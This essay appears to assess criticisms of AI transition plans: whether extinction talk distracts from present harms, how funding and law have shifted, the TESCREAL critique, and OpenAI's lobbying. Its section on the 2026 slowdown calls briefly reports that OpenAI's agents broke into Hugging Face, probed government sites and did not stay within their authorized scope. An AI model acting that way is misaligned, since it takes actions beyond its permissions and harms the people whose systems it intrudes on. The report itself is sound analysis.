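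O'Sullivan says that attention, resources and regulation are all moving toward hypothetical systems. Experiments can show whether readers' concerns change, but showing a shift in funding or regulation requires grant records or statutes.

### Attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

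One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few lines of text. Other groups read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

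As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The effect was less certain when participants used a ten-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
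|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few results will look meaningful by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first figure, a rise of 0.18, remained statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that favors the distraction claim, narrowly missed the usual threshold. It didn't recur in the larger third study, whose results are consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

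These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening article about superintelligence makes its readers forget about discrimination, but they don't test long exposure. Participants read five headlines once, and the control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction. The rating scales also let people worry more about one problem without worrying less about another, whereas a senator with time for one AI bill or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. Senators and foundations also respond to lobbyists, staff and donors, whose influence the experiments didn't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey of research on how people humanize AI, also concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to political agendas and funding.

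Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered the power of large technology companies or the infrastructure on which AI depends. That is a fair criticism of those papers. But the review's sample consists of papers mainly about existential risk, so it can't show whether this work led researchers elsewhere to write less about present harms.

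According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

### Money

The critics' figure for alignment funding comes from Loi and colleagues, who write that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. Their source is a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, so the total covers only the years up to then. It may also include policy work, since the foundation's grants on AI risk have paid for some, including $55 million in 2019 to start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also point to OpenAI's grants for research on superhuman systems, which began in 2023 with $10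 million, and to the British government's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million.

There seems to be no comparable total for AI ethics. DAIR opened in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. In November 2023 ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI that serves the public, and in October 2025 a coalition with some of the same members pledged $500 million over five years. These pledges cover education and the arts as well as discrimination and surveillance, whereas the $336 million is an estimate of grants already made. Comparing the figures therefore doesn't show that either field is well or poorly funded.

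Even a good comparison wouldn't prove that one field took money from the other. That would be true only if the funders of alignment research would otherwise have paid for AI ethics. Open Philanthropy's other main causes included global health and the welfare of farm animals, so its AI budget would probably have gone to malaria programs before DAIR. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding. That doesn't rule out diversion, because their funding might have grown faster without the competition.

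Both fields are small compared with the industry they study. Private investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, according to AI Index figures that Swoboda and colleagues quote. That is about 75 times Open Philanthropy's total for all earlier years.

Critics may have a stronger case that planning for superintelligence draws researchers away from present harms than that it draws grants away. O'Sullivan says that young researchers see money and prestige in studying superintelligence and plan their careers accordingly. He offers no numbers, but counting doctoral projects or first jobs could test the claim. Loi and colleagues argue more narrowly that, within alignment funding, work on extinction leaves less money for nearer dangers such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. This claim is easier to believe because the same funders choose between the two.

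Transition plans can also come with funding. Alongside its twenty ideas, OpenAI set up a pilot program of fellowships, research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for work that builds on those ideas. A scholar of workplace surveillance could apply, since one of the ideas concerns workers' influence over AI, but OpenAI would choose which questions to fund.

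### Law

O'Sullivan supports his claim about regulation with three examples, some of which fit it better than others. The first is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. O'Sullivan acknowledges that the order mentions civil rights and labor, and he correctly says that it put its firmest duties on companies with the largest models. Developers who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to report their plans and safety test results. O'Sullivan is wrong that they had to show their models stayed within specified safety limits, because the order set none.

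The order also did much to address present harms. In March 2024, it led the White House budget office to require federal agencies to assess any AI that affected people's rights, and to stop using it if they could not meet minimum standards. President Trump revoked the whole order, including its duties on large models, on January 20, 2025. O'Sullivan's essay, published almost eleven months later, describes the order in the present tense.

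His second example, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, supports his argument better. The government created it in 2023 to study the most advanced models, and its successor, the AI Security Institute, concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But in February 2025 the institute also started a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including to produce child abuse images. The institute does research and has no power to regulate. Its creation shows that ministers gave some of their attention to advanced models, but it isn't evidence that they dropped a law to protect workers or defendants.

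O'Sullivan's third example, the European Union's AI Act, mostly counts against his argument. He admits that the act tries to regulate present harms, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe those harms as its focus. The act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, credit, education and policing. O'Sullivan describes its chapter on general-purpose models as dealing with risks at some unknown time in the future, but the chapter applies to models that companies are already selling.

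Bareis and colleagues offer other signs of influence. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. The center also helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Loi and colleagues add that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich helped to lead the Senate's forums on AI. These examples show that people worried about extinction had access to power, but they are weaker evidence that this access changed policy. Only one of the nine Senate forums was about doomsday scenarios, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the same month he signed several bills on deepfakes.

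Bareis and colleagues also say that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move existential risk to the center of American policy. That is hard to believe of Andreessen, because in the manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyzed, he treats fear of AI as an enemy of progress.

In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues cited the California veto as evidence that politicians were attending to present problems. Events since then support that claim less well.

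| Date | Measure | Who it concerns | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | EU bans on social scoring, emotion recognition at work and some police uses of face recognition | Makers and users of these systems | The bans took effect |
| June 2025 | UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Organizations that automate decisions about people | Parliament loosened earlier restrictions |
| August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models | AI developers | The duties took effect |
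| September 2025 | California's SB 53, on catastrophic risk | Developers of the largest models | Newsom signed it |
| October 2025 | California's SB 7, on automated discipline and dismissal | Employers | Newsom vetoed it |
| January 2026 | Illinois law against discriminatory AI in employment | Employers | The law took effect |
| July 2026 | EU amendments to the AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk systems | The EU postponed their duties |

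The last row may matter most to the people AI ethics scholars study. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendments moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, and added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. A job applicant rejected by a program this year has to wait for protections that legislators passed in 2024. Meanwhile, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

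California followed a similar pattern. Governor Newsom signed a law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and within two weeks he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to fire people. For O'Sullivan, this would have been a better example than the Biden order of rules about future dangers advancing while rules about present ones failed.

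The stated reasons do not support his explanation, however. Newsom objected that SB 7 would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. The European Commission wanted to reduce companies' costs and said that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. Neither argument depends on superintelligence. A simpler explanation is that SB 53 affects a handful of developers, while SB 7 would have affected every employer in the state that used such software, and employers are good at defeating bills. A governor who has signed a law on catastrophic risk may still find it easier to refuse the next AI bill, because he can say he has already acted. That would count as distraction, but evidence for it would have to come from the people who make these decisions.

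Illinois is an exception because its law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. California's civil rights regulators adopted rules on automated hiring decisions that took effect in October 2025, the month of Newsom's veto. Legislators and regulators can evidently write such rules while superintelligence is constantly in the news.

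### What the plans would do about systems already in use

Some planners do discuss the harms that AI ethics scholars study. Scher and colleagues discuss mass surveillance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss AI-enabled dictatorship. OpenAI goes furthest toward a remedy by proposing to give workers a formal say, so that their jobs become better, safer and fairer. A law based on that idea could cover the scheduling and monitoring software that warehouses use today.

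Most of the plans' main mechanisms would not cover such software, because they apply to chips, very large models or the companies that build them. The program that ProPublica investigated in 2016 scored defendants from their criminal records and answers to a questionnaire, and an ordinary computer could run it. It would fall far below the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, and inspectors tracing advanced chips under Plan A would have no reason to look for it. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could test a model for bias, but they wouldn't see what a landlord or police force did with it. OpenAI's proposed audits are for the most capable models. Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a law about the biggest models could overlook smaller, specialized ones that might be just as disruptive.

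Whether this is a fault depends on each plan's purpose. Scher and colleagues have a good defense because their agreement is meant only to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe. Many of the countries that might sign already have laws against discrimination, and a limit on training would not stop them from passing more. Adding rules on hiring or policing would give the United States and China another subject to disagree about and make an agreement less likely. There is also a general case for planning separately for rare disasters. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a Nature editorial that had urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, defends the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A plan to prevent such a disaster can leave the harms of today's hiring software to other laws without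 denying them.

The opposite answer is that present harms can contribute to the catastrophes that planners fear. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI can raise the risk of later catastrophes through its effects on society and politics, even if nobody ever builds an unaligned general AI. Loi and colleagues give an example in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate can't deal with an existential threat. On this view, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival has a reason to care about discrimination and surveillance now.

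This argument is stronger when fewer steps separate the present harm from the catastrophe. The 2022 paper proposes mechanisms without estimating how likely they are, and Loi and colleagues admit that researchers have yet to establish how far longtermists neglect risks of this kind. Biased hiring could lead to extinction only through a long and uncertain series of steps, but surveillance could lead to dictatorship in far fewer. A ruler who wanted to use AI to stay in power, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, would probably begin with the face recognition and predictive policing systems that many police forces already own. A plan to prevent AI-enabled dictatorship would therefore be incomplete if it didn't address those systems.

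The same reasoning applies to parts of the plans that depend on automated administration. Under Plan A, the office that decides who qualifies for the citizens' dividend and investigates suspected fraud would surely use AI by the 2030s. Governments have automated such work badly before. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income calculations to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Dutch tax officials, who relied in part on a risk-scoring program, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Research on these past systems would matter most to people who depend on the dividend for their whole income.

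OpenAI has the weakest case for treating present harms as outside its scope, because it invited the comparison with the New Deal. A company that proposes to rewrite the social contract can't easily exclude unfair dismissal by software, and its proposal on workers suggests that it doesn't want to. Scher and colleagues can exclude dismissals, but not surveillance carried out under their own agreement. They admit the risk of authoritarian abuse, so even an agreement with a narrow purpose should limit what officials may do with the information they collect.

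## Do the authors' beliefs and interests discredit the plans?

Some critics object more to the people who wrote the transition plans than to the plans themselves. They say the planners hold an ideology descended from eugenics, or would profit from the policies they recommend. Either accusation could be true without the other, and either could be true of someone who wrote a sound plan. To discredit a plan, a critic has to show that the belief or the interest changed what the planners proposed.

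### The TESCREAL argument

In April 2024, the journal First Monday published the best-known argument about belief, by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build AGI. In a talk the two gave before the paper came out, transcribed in Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says the people behind this effort belonged to so many overlapping movements that listing each person's movements became unmanageable. Gebru and Torres therefore combined the initials of seven movements into the acronym TESCREAL. The table is based on the educational nonprofit Globaia's digest of the paper.

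| Ideology | What its followers believe | Someone associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman". | Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with the help of free markets. | Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute |
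| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring a break in human history. | Ray Kurzweil, who predicts it for 2045 |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. | Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and many members think AI is the most important thing to reason about. | Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of LessWrong |
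| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good. | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. | Nick Bostrom |

Gebru and Torres trace the seven movements to eugenics. As Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary of their paper, early eugenicists followed the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and wanted people with traits they valued to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, thought humanity could go further and transcend itself. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call the movement that formed around this possibility a second wave of eugenics. Its supporters, the modern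 transhumanists, say that individuals would choose enhancements freely, but Torres doubts that such a program would stay voluntary in practice.

The movements also share members and funders. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Jaiswal, the paper reports that tens of billions of dollars in contributions came from current and former billionaires who belong to the movements or share their vision of the future, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

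Gebru and Torres then try to show that old attitudes survived along with the old goal. They cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. They note that Bostrom's 2002 paper on threats to humanity's future listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children. They also cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a system the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested for scoring people. Under this system, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and people who worked on AI scored higher than those who worked on poverty or climate change.

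The last step connects the movements to AGI. Goertzel co-wrote the first book on AGI and wanted to create "transhuman AGI" that would succeed humanity, not just serve it. In the talk, Gebru describes a cycle that has repeated every few years. Musk and Thiel helped fund DeepMind, Musk and others founded OpenAI in alarm after Google bought DeepMind, and people who thought OpenAI wasn't committed enough to effective altruism left to found Anthropic. She says each group promised utopia if it succeeded and warned of an apocalypse if someone else built AGI first.

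Gebru and Torres think this history explains harms that people suffer now. They argue that developers who want a machine that can do anything build systems without a defined purpose, and nobody can design proper tests for such systems. These developers also consume enormous amounts of data and energy, and they avoid answering for their products by calling themselves safety organizations. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems with a stated use, which engineers can test. This recommendation doesn't depend on the history, because a system meant to do everything would be hard to test even if transhumanism had a blameless past.

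### The replies to Gebru and Torres

In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. The blogger argues that if descent from eugenics made a view eugenic, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that critics should say which belief is wrong and why, instead of condemning several movements together because they share members.

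This rebuts the argument from ancestry but not the evidence about attitudes. Cremer's account concerns an organization that MacAskill co-founded, not a biologist who died in 1975. The answer to that evidence is that nobody has counted how common such attitudes are. Torres says in the talk that their first article on the subject cataloged "some of the more egregious and shocking instances". Such a catalog proves that some members held these views, but not that most members did, or that the people who wrote the transition plans do.

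Brennan gives the fullest reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan accepts that the acronym identifies assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But people can share these assumptions without sharing an ideology. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and Brennan says Torres rarely makes that distinction. This criticism fits Torres's articles better than the 2024 paper. Jaiswal says that Gebru and Torres acknowledge in the paper that not everyone who pursues AGI holds these views.

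Torres also argues that longtermists would sacrifice living people for a distant utopia. In the talk, they cite an estimate of 10^58 possible future people, far more than the 1.3 billion people in poverty. Brennan answers that analytic ethics is full of repugnant thought experiments, and that ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. Brennan concedes that effective altruists do act on some of their conclusions, but Torres has found little evidence that they act on the repugnant ones. Large funders in effective altruism divide their money between present and future people. The people who worry about AI generally expect it within decades, so they aren't gambling on a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan thinks longtermism should make people worry more about climate change, which the philosopher Toby Ord gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction. Longtermists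 put AI first because they think it is more dangerous, and Brennan writes that philosophy doesn't really enter into this disagreement.

According to *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Torres quoted a sentence by Bostrom without its opening words, "for standard utilitarians". The cut made Bostrom appear to endorse a theory he doesn't hold, when he was only working out what follows from it. If the post is right, that is a reason to check Torres's quotations against the originals, but the missing words don't affect the evidence about funders or the Extropian messages.

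Brennan ends by using Torres's beliefs to discredit Torres's critique, much as Torres does to longtermists. Torres has called for a halt to technological innovation, and Brennan traces the whole critique to a rejection of progress that would leave premature babies without ventilators. That may be a good objection to Torres's own program, but it can't show that Torres is wrong about longtermism. It also doesn't apply to Gebru, who builds AI systems and wants them to have a defined purpose.

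### Which plans need longtermism?

Gebru and Torres wrote before any of the six plans existed, so they can't have misread them. Their paper is relevant because it connects the seven ideologies with several people and organizations behind the plans, including MacAskill, Sam Altman and MIRI. The useful test is whether a proposal would still make sense to someone who cared only about people alive today.

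Most of the proposals would make sense even to someone who rejects the beliefs that Gebru and Torres criticize. OpenAI's ideas about income and work are for people whose jobs may change soon, and Dario Amodei's three steps apply to models that companies are training now. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weapons from terrorists and to prevent any one state from dominating its rivals. Scher and colleagues want to prevent extinction, which would kill eight billion living people as well as prevent future lives. Plan A, as the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes it in *Executive summary*, addresses anyone who fears losing control of AI or seeing power concentrated in a few hands. The epilogue of its scenario, where people hand control to AIs they have confirmed to be aligned, is the part closest to the future Gebru and Torres describe, but a government could carry out the treaty without handing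 over control.

Of the plans, MacAskill and Moorhouse's depends the most on longtermism. In 2019, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves wrote that people evaluating actions can often ignore the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years. The plan doesn't follow that rule, since it is about decisions governments may face within a decade. A new weapon or an AI-enabled dictatorship would harm people alive now. But ownership of distant space resources matters mainly to people who would live far in the future, so a reader who rejects longtermism can reasonably rank that issue last.

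Longtermism could also affect how long a halt should last. The case for speed is strongest if superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, and on that assumption each year of waiting would let that many die. A halt that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points would save an expected 800 million of the people now living, about as many as would die in 13 years of waiting. To save as many people as would die waiting, Plan A's ten-year delay would have to lower the chance by 7.5 points, and a 30-year halt by 22.5. If superintelligence could cure less, longer halts would be justified. MIRI's researchers think the danger is so great that they can defend decades of delay counting only people now living, whereas someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent would have to count future generations to justify the same halt.

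Military enforcement raises the same issue. Hendrycks and colleagues treat attacks on data centers as a last resort. Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would allow strikes on a country developing AI, even at some risk of nuclear war, and Torres criticizes him for it. Brennan replies that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres favors a moratorium on AI research without saying who would enforce it. Both of Brennan's points are good, but how much risk of war to accept depends on a person's values. A longtermist will accept a greater risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction than someone who counts only living people would, because some people would probably survive the war and could have descendants. People asked to accept that risk are entitled to know how those proposing it weigh living people against future generations.

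### Plans as marketing or regulatory capture

Critics who write about interests mostly mean those of companies. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power*, calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments" because officials who accept that it is coming and will solve their other problems can hardly justify a rule that might delay it. The institute calls the American government the "chief enabler" of the race to AGI under both Presidents Biden and Trump, because it used investment, executive authority and inaction on regulation to push American firms ahead. On this view, companies don't have to deceive officials who already want the same thing. The report predates OpenAI's paper and concerns the race to AGI in general.

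Salvaggio applies the suspicion to OpenAI's plan, using the term "policymercial" for marketing copy that a company presents as policy. In one passage, OpenAI asks policymakers to help workers start companies by using AI for the overhead. Salvaggio says the passage gives state and federal governments no role. In another, OpenAI proposes a "Right to AI" and compares access to language models with access to electricity. It mentions schools and underserved communities, then moves directly to faster construction of the energy supply that AI companies need. Salvaggio also objects to the proposed public wealth fund, which would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI. He says it would enroll the whole country in a generative AI mutual fund.

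The objection to the fund is serious because the conflict of interest would spread to voters. Citizens whose payments depended on AI companies' profits would lose money whenever a legislature restrained those companies. But the fund would also invest in firms that only use AI, which would make the payments less dependent on AI companies' profits. The Right to AI could enrich OpenAI and still help people, so the comparison with electricity should be judged on its merits. The New Deal brought power to American farms largely through government loans to customer-owned cooperatives. Following that example, a government could fund public or cooperative AI services without buying anything from OpenAI.

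In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Nemitz (2026), a former director at the European Commission, argues that OpenAI is engaged in regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. He compares OpenAI's paper with its lobbying. He cites an investigation by two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that OpenAI and four larger companies had shaped the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models and weakened its requirements on copyright and discrimination. He also notes that Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Finally, he cites an EU secrecy rule on data centers that Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, obtained with a trade group. This is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because Microsoft is a separate company.

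Nemitz suspects that OpenAI wants audits because only rich companies could afford them, which would protect it from competitors. He also accuses OpenAI of fighting binding rules, but if audits protected the company, it should have welcomed a law that required them. He quotes OpenAI as wanting to reserve stronger controls for certain models and preserve "a vibrant ecosystem of less powerful systems". A rule that exempted smaller competitors would do little to protect OpenAI from them, although it might burden a startup at the moment it caught up. The two charges are consistent only if OpenAI wants rules that it has helped to write and opposes those it hasn't. Its conduct in California provides a test of whether it does.

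### OpenAI and SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. OpenAI lobbied for the veto. Salvaggio compares the bill with what OpenAI proposed nineteen months later.

| Subject | OpenAI's paper, 2026 | SB 1047, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Audits of the most capable models, to standards developed with national security agencies | A yearly audit of each covered developer by an outside auditor |
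| Incidents | Incident reporting | A report to the state attorney general within 72 hours |
| Access | A "Right to AI", with subsidized access to models | CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups |

OpenAI's proposals do resemble the bill on audits and incidents, which supports Salvaggio's complaint that OpenAI praises in general terms what it fought in a specific bill. They differ mainly in enforcement. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required a written safety protocol, and let the attorney general sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe, while Nemitz describes OpenAI's proposals as largely non-binding. A company could sincerely favor audits and still oppose lawsuits, but supporting audits would then require little of it.

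Salvaggio goes too far when he treats CalCompute as a version of the Right to AI. Researchers could have used a public cluster to train models that competed with OpenAI's, whereas subsidized access to existing models would bring the company customers. This difference supports his claim about marketing more than his claim that OpenAI has adopted an idea it once helped defeat.

He also considers the charitable explanation that OpenAI shared the bill's goals but thought states were the wrong regulators, or disliked the details. The company did say in 2024 that the federal government should make such rules. But it also said, as Nemitz notes, that the bill threatened the growth of AI and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, so it wasn't objecting only to regulation by states. OpenAI's later actions mostly count against the charitable explanation. In March 2025 it asked the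 White House for relief from state laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership. If it had objected only to state regulation, it could have asked for a binding federal law instead. It did ask for one in September 2026, according to Reuters in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. By then, its agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Senate was about to investigate.

A company's interests don't fully predict its position, either. Anthropic sells products similar to OpenAI's and would have had to obey the same bill, but it told Newsom in August 2024 that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, so OpenAI's lobbying alone doesn't explain it.

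### The slowdown calls of 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, the people with the most to gain from AI began to say that it should slow down. By late September, Amodei, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had all supported a slowdown, though they disagreed about how to do it. Critics quickly called this self-interest. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report published by WKAR, quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open AI models with backing from the United Arab Emirates. Bellamy estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that in an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today" would dominate the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Alvaro Bedoya,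 a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said rivals who were locked out could only sell themselves to the leaders or close.

Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected in particular to a slowdown that companies coordinate in private. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement that would delay improvements to products they pay for. Bellamy and Frosst have interests too, because a company that is behind gains if the race continues. Rejecting Amodei's argument because of his motives would therefore mean rejecting theirs as well.

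The leading firms gave something up during these months, and OpenAI gave up the most. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that for two weeks it paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It paused training again in September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

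These pauses are hard to explain as an attempt by the leading companies to entrench themselves, because a company that stops alone helps its rivals catch up. But the companies kept selling new models. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to pause, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. The pauses are evidence that the companies took the danger from their own agents seriously, at least as a danger to themselves, but not that an agreement among them would be fair to everyone else.

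Whether a slowdown entrenches the leading developers depends on its design. If every developer had to stop where it was, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. If only models above a certain level of capability had to wait, the institute could reach that level in about half a year, and the leaders would lose their advantage. The critics' fear therefore applies much less to a capability limit than to a freeze. Frosst objects to private coordination, and a government could answer that objection by setting the limit publicly and applying it to every developer.

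The theory that slowing down serves the industry fits Plan A poorly. The plan would require the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. In a passage quoted by hardlyworking1, it says "we expect strong opposition to Plan A from the leading AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. But the plan would also give incumbents some advantage, because it advises against releasing the parameters of the most capable models, which would hurt small firms that build on open models. And the companies' opposition is only a forecast so far. Plan A also says the companies will "rationalize arguments" for keeping their power, which is itself an argument from motive. A company might have a good objection to the plan despite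 its interest in the outcome.

### When a motive is evidence

Engineers with nothing at stake can check whether inspectors could find a hidden cluster of chips, so readers can judge MIRI's proposal without trusting MIRI. If the proposal works, it also works for people who find MIRI's beliefs repellent. Rejecting it because of those beliefs would be the genetic fallacy.

An author's motives matter more when the author makes claims that outsiders can't check. Most of what the public knows about the conduct of OpenAI's agents came from OpenAI, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude had led. Both companies benefit if customers think their systems are powerful and regulators think those systems are under control. That interest is a reason to want someone else to examine the records, though it doesn't make the reports false. The evaluators Amodei proposes to place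 inside companies could do this, provided the companies can't choose what the evaluators see or dismiss them for what they find.

Who wrote a plan also matters when the plan relies on its author to keep a promise. Salvaggio recalls that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence. He says the team received 1 or 2 percent, on aging hardware, before the company dissolved it. That record is more useful than any theory of Altman's character for judging his pledge to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators. A law with penalties would reduce the need to guess whether OpenAI meant what it wrote, because the company would have to comply either way.

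Finally, interest can influence which proposals an author makes. Nemitz says OpenAI's paper never mentions antitrust enforcement. If he is right, that omission is unsurprising from a company that antitrust officials might investigate, and readers should ask which other remedies are missing. Salvaggio makes a related point about OpenAI's call for public input on alignment, which the company could start seeking tomorrow without waiting for a government. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States build more military drones, and Eric Schmidt, a coauthor, has founded a company that makes them. A government should consult someone with no stake in drone sales before acting on that recommendation. Schmidt's company has no bearing, however, on whether rival states would sabotage an attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence.

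## Would workers gain power, or only an income?

Workers who lose their jobs to AI lose their wages and also the ability to stop work, which is how workers have often forced employers and governments to listen. At least two of the transition plans, those from OpenAI and the AI Futures Project, propose payments to the public, so critics are wrong about those two when they sometimes say that the plans ignore jobs. Labor critics make a stronger objection when they accept that the payments would arrive and ask what people could do if a later government cut them.

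### What OpenAI and the AI Futures Project offer

OpenAI's main proposal on income is a public wealth fund in which every citizen would have a stake. In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) complains that OpenAI doesn't specify where the money would come from. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would supply part of it, which leaves open how much they would contribute.

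According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, OpenAI reportedly offered the Trump administration 5 percent of the company. At the $852 billion valuation of spring 2026, that stake would be worth about $43 billion, or a one-time payment of about $125 for each American. A fund that spent 4 percent of its value each year would need about $80 trillion, nearly forty times what Norway's oil fund holds, to pay every adult $12,000 a year. It could grow that large only if AI made companies far more valuable and the public owned much of them.

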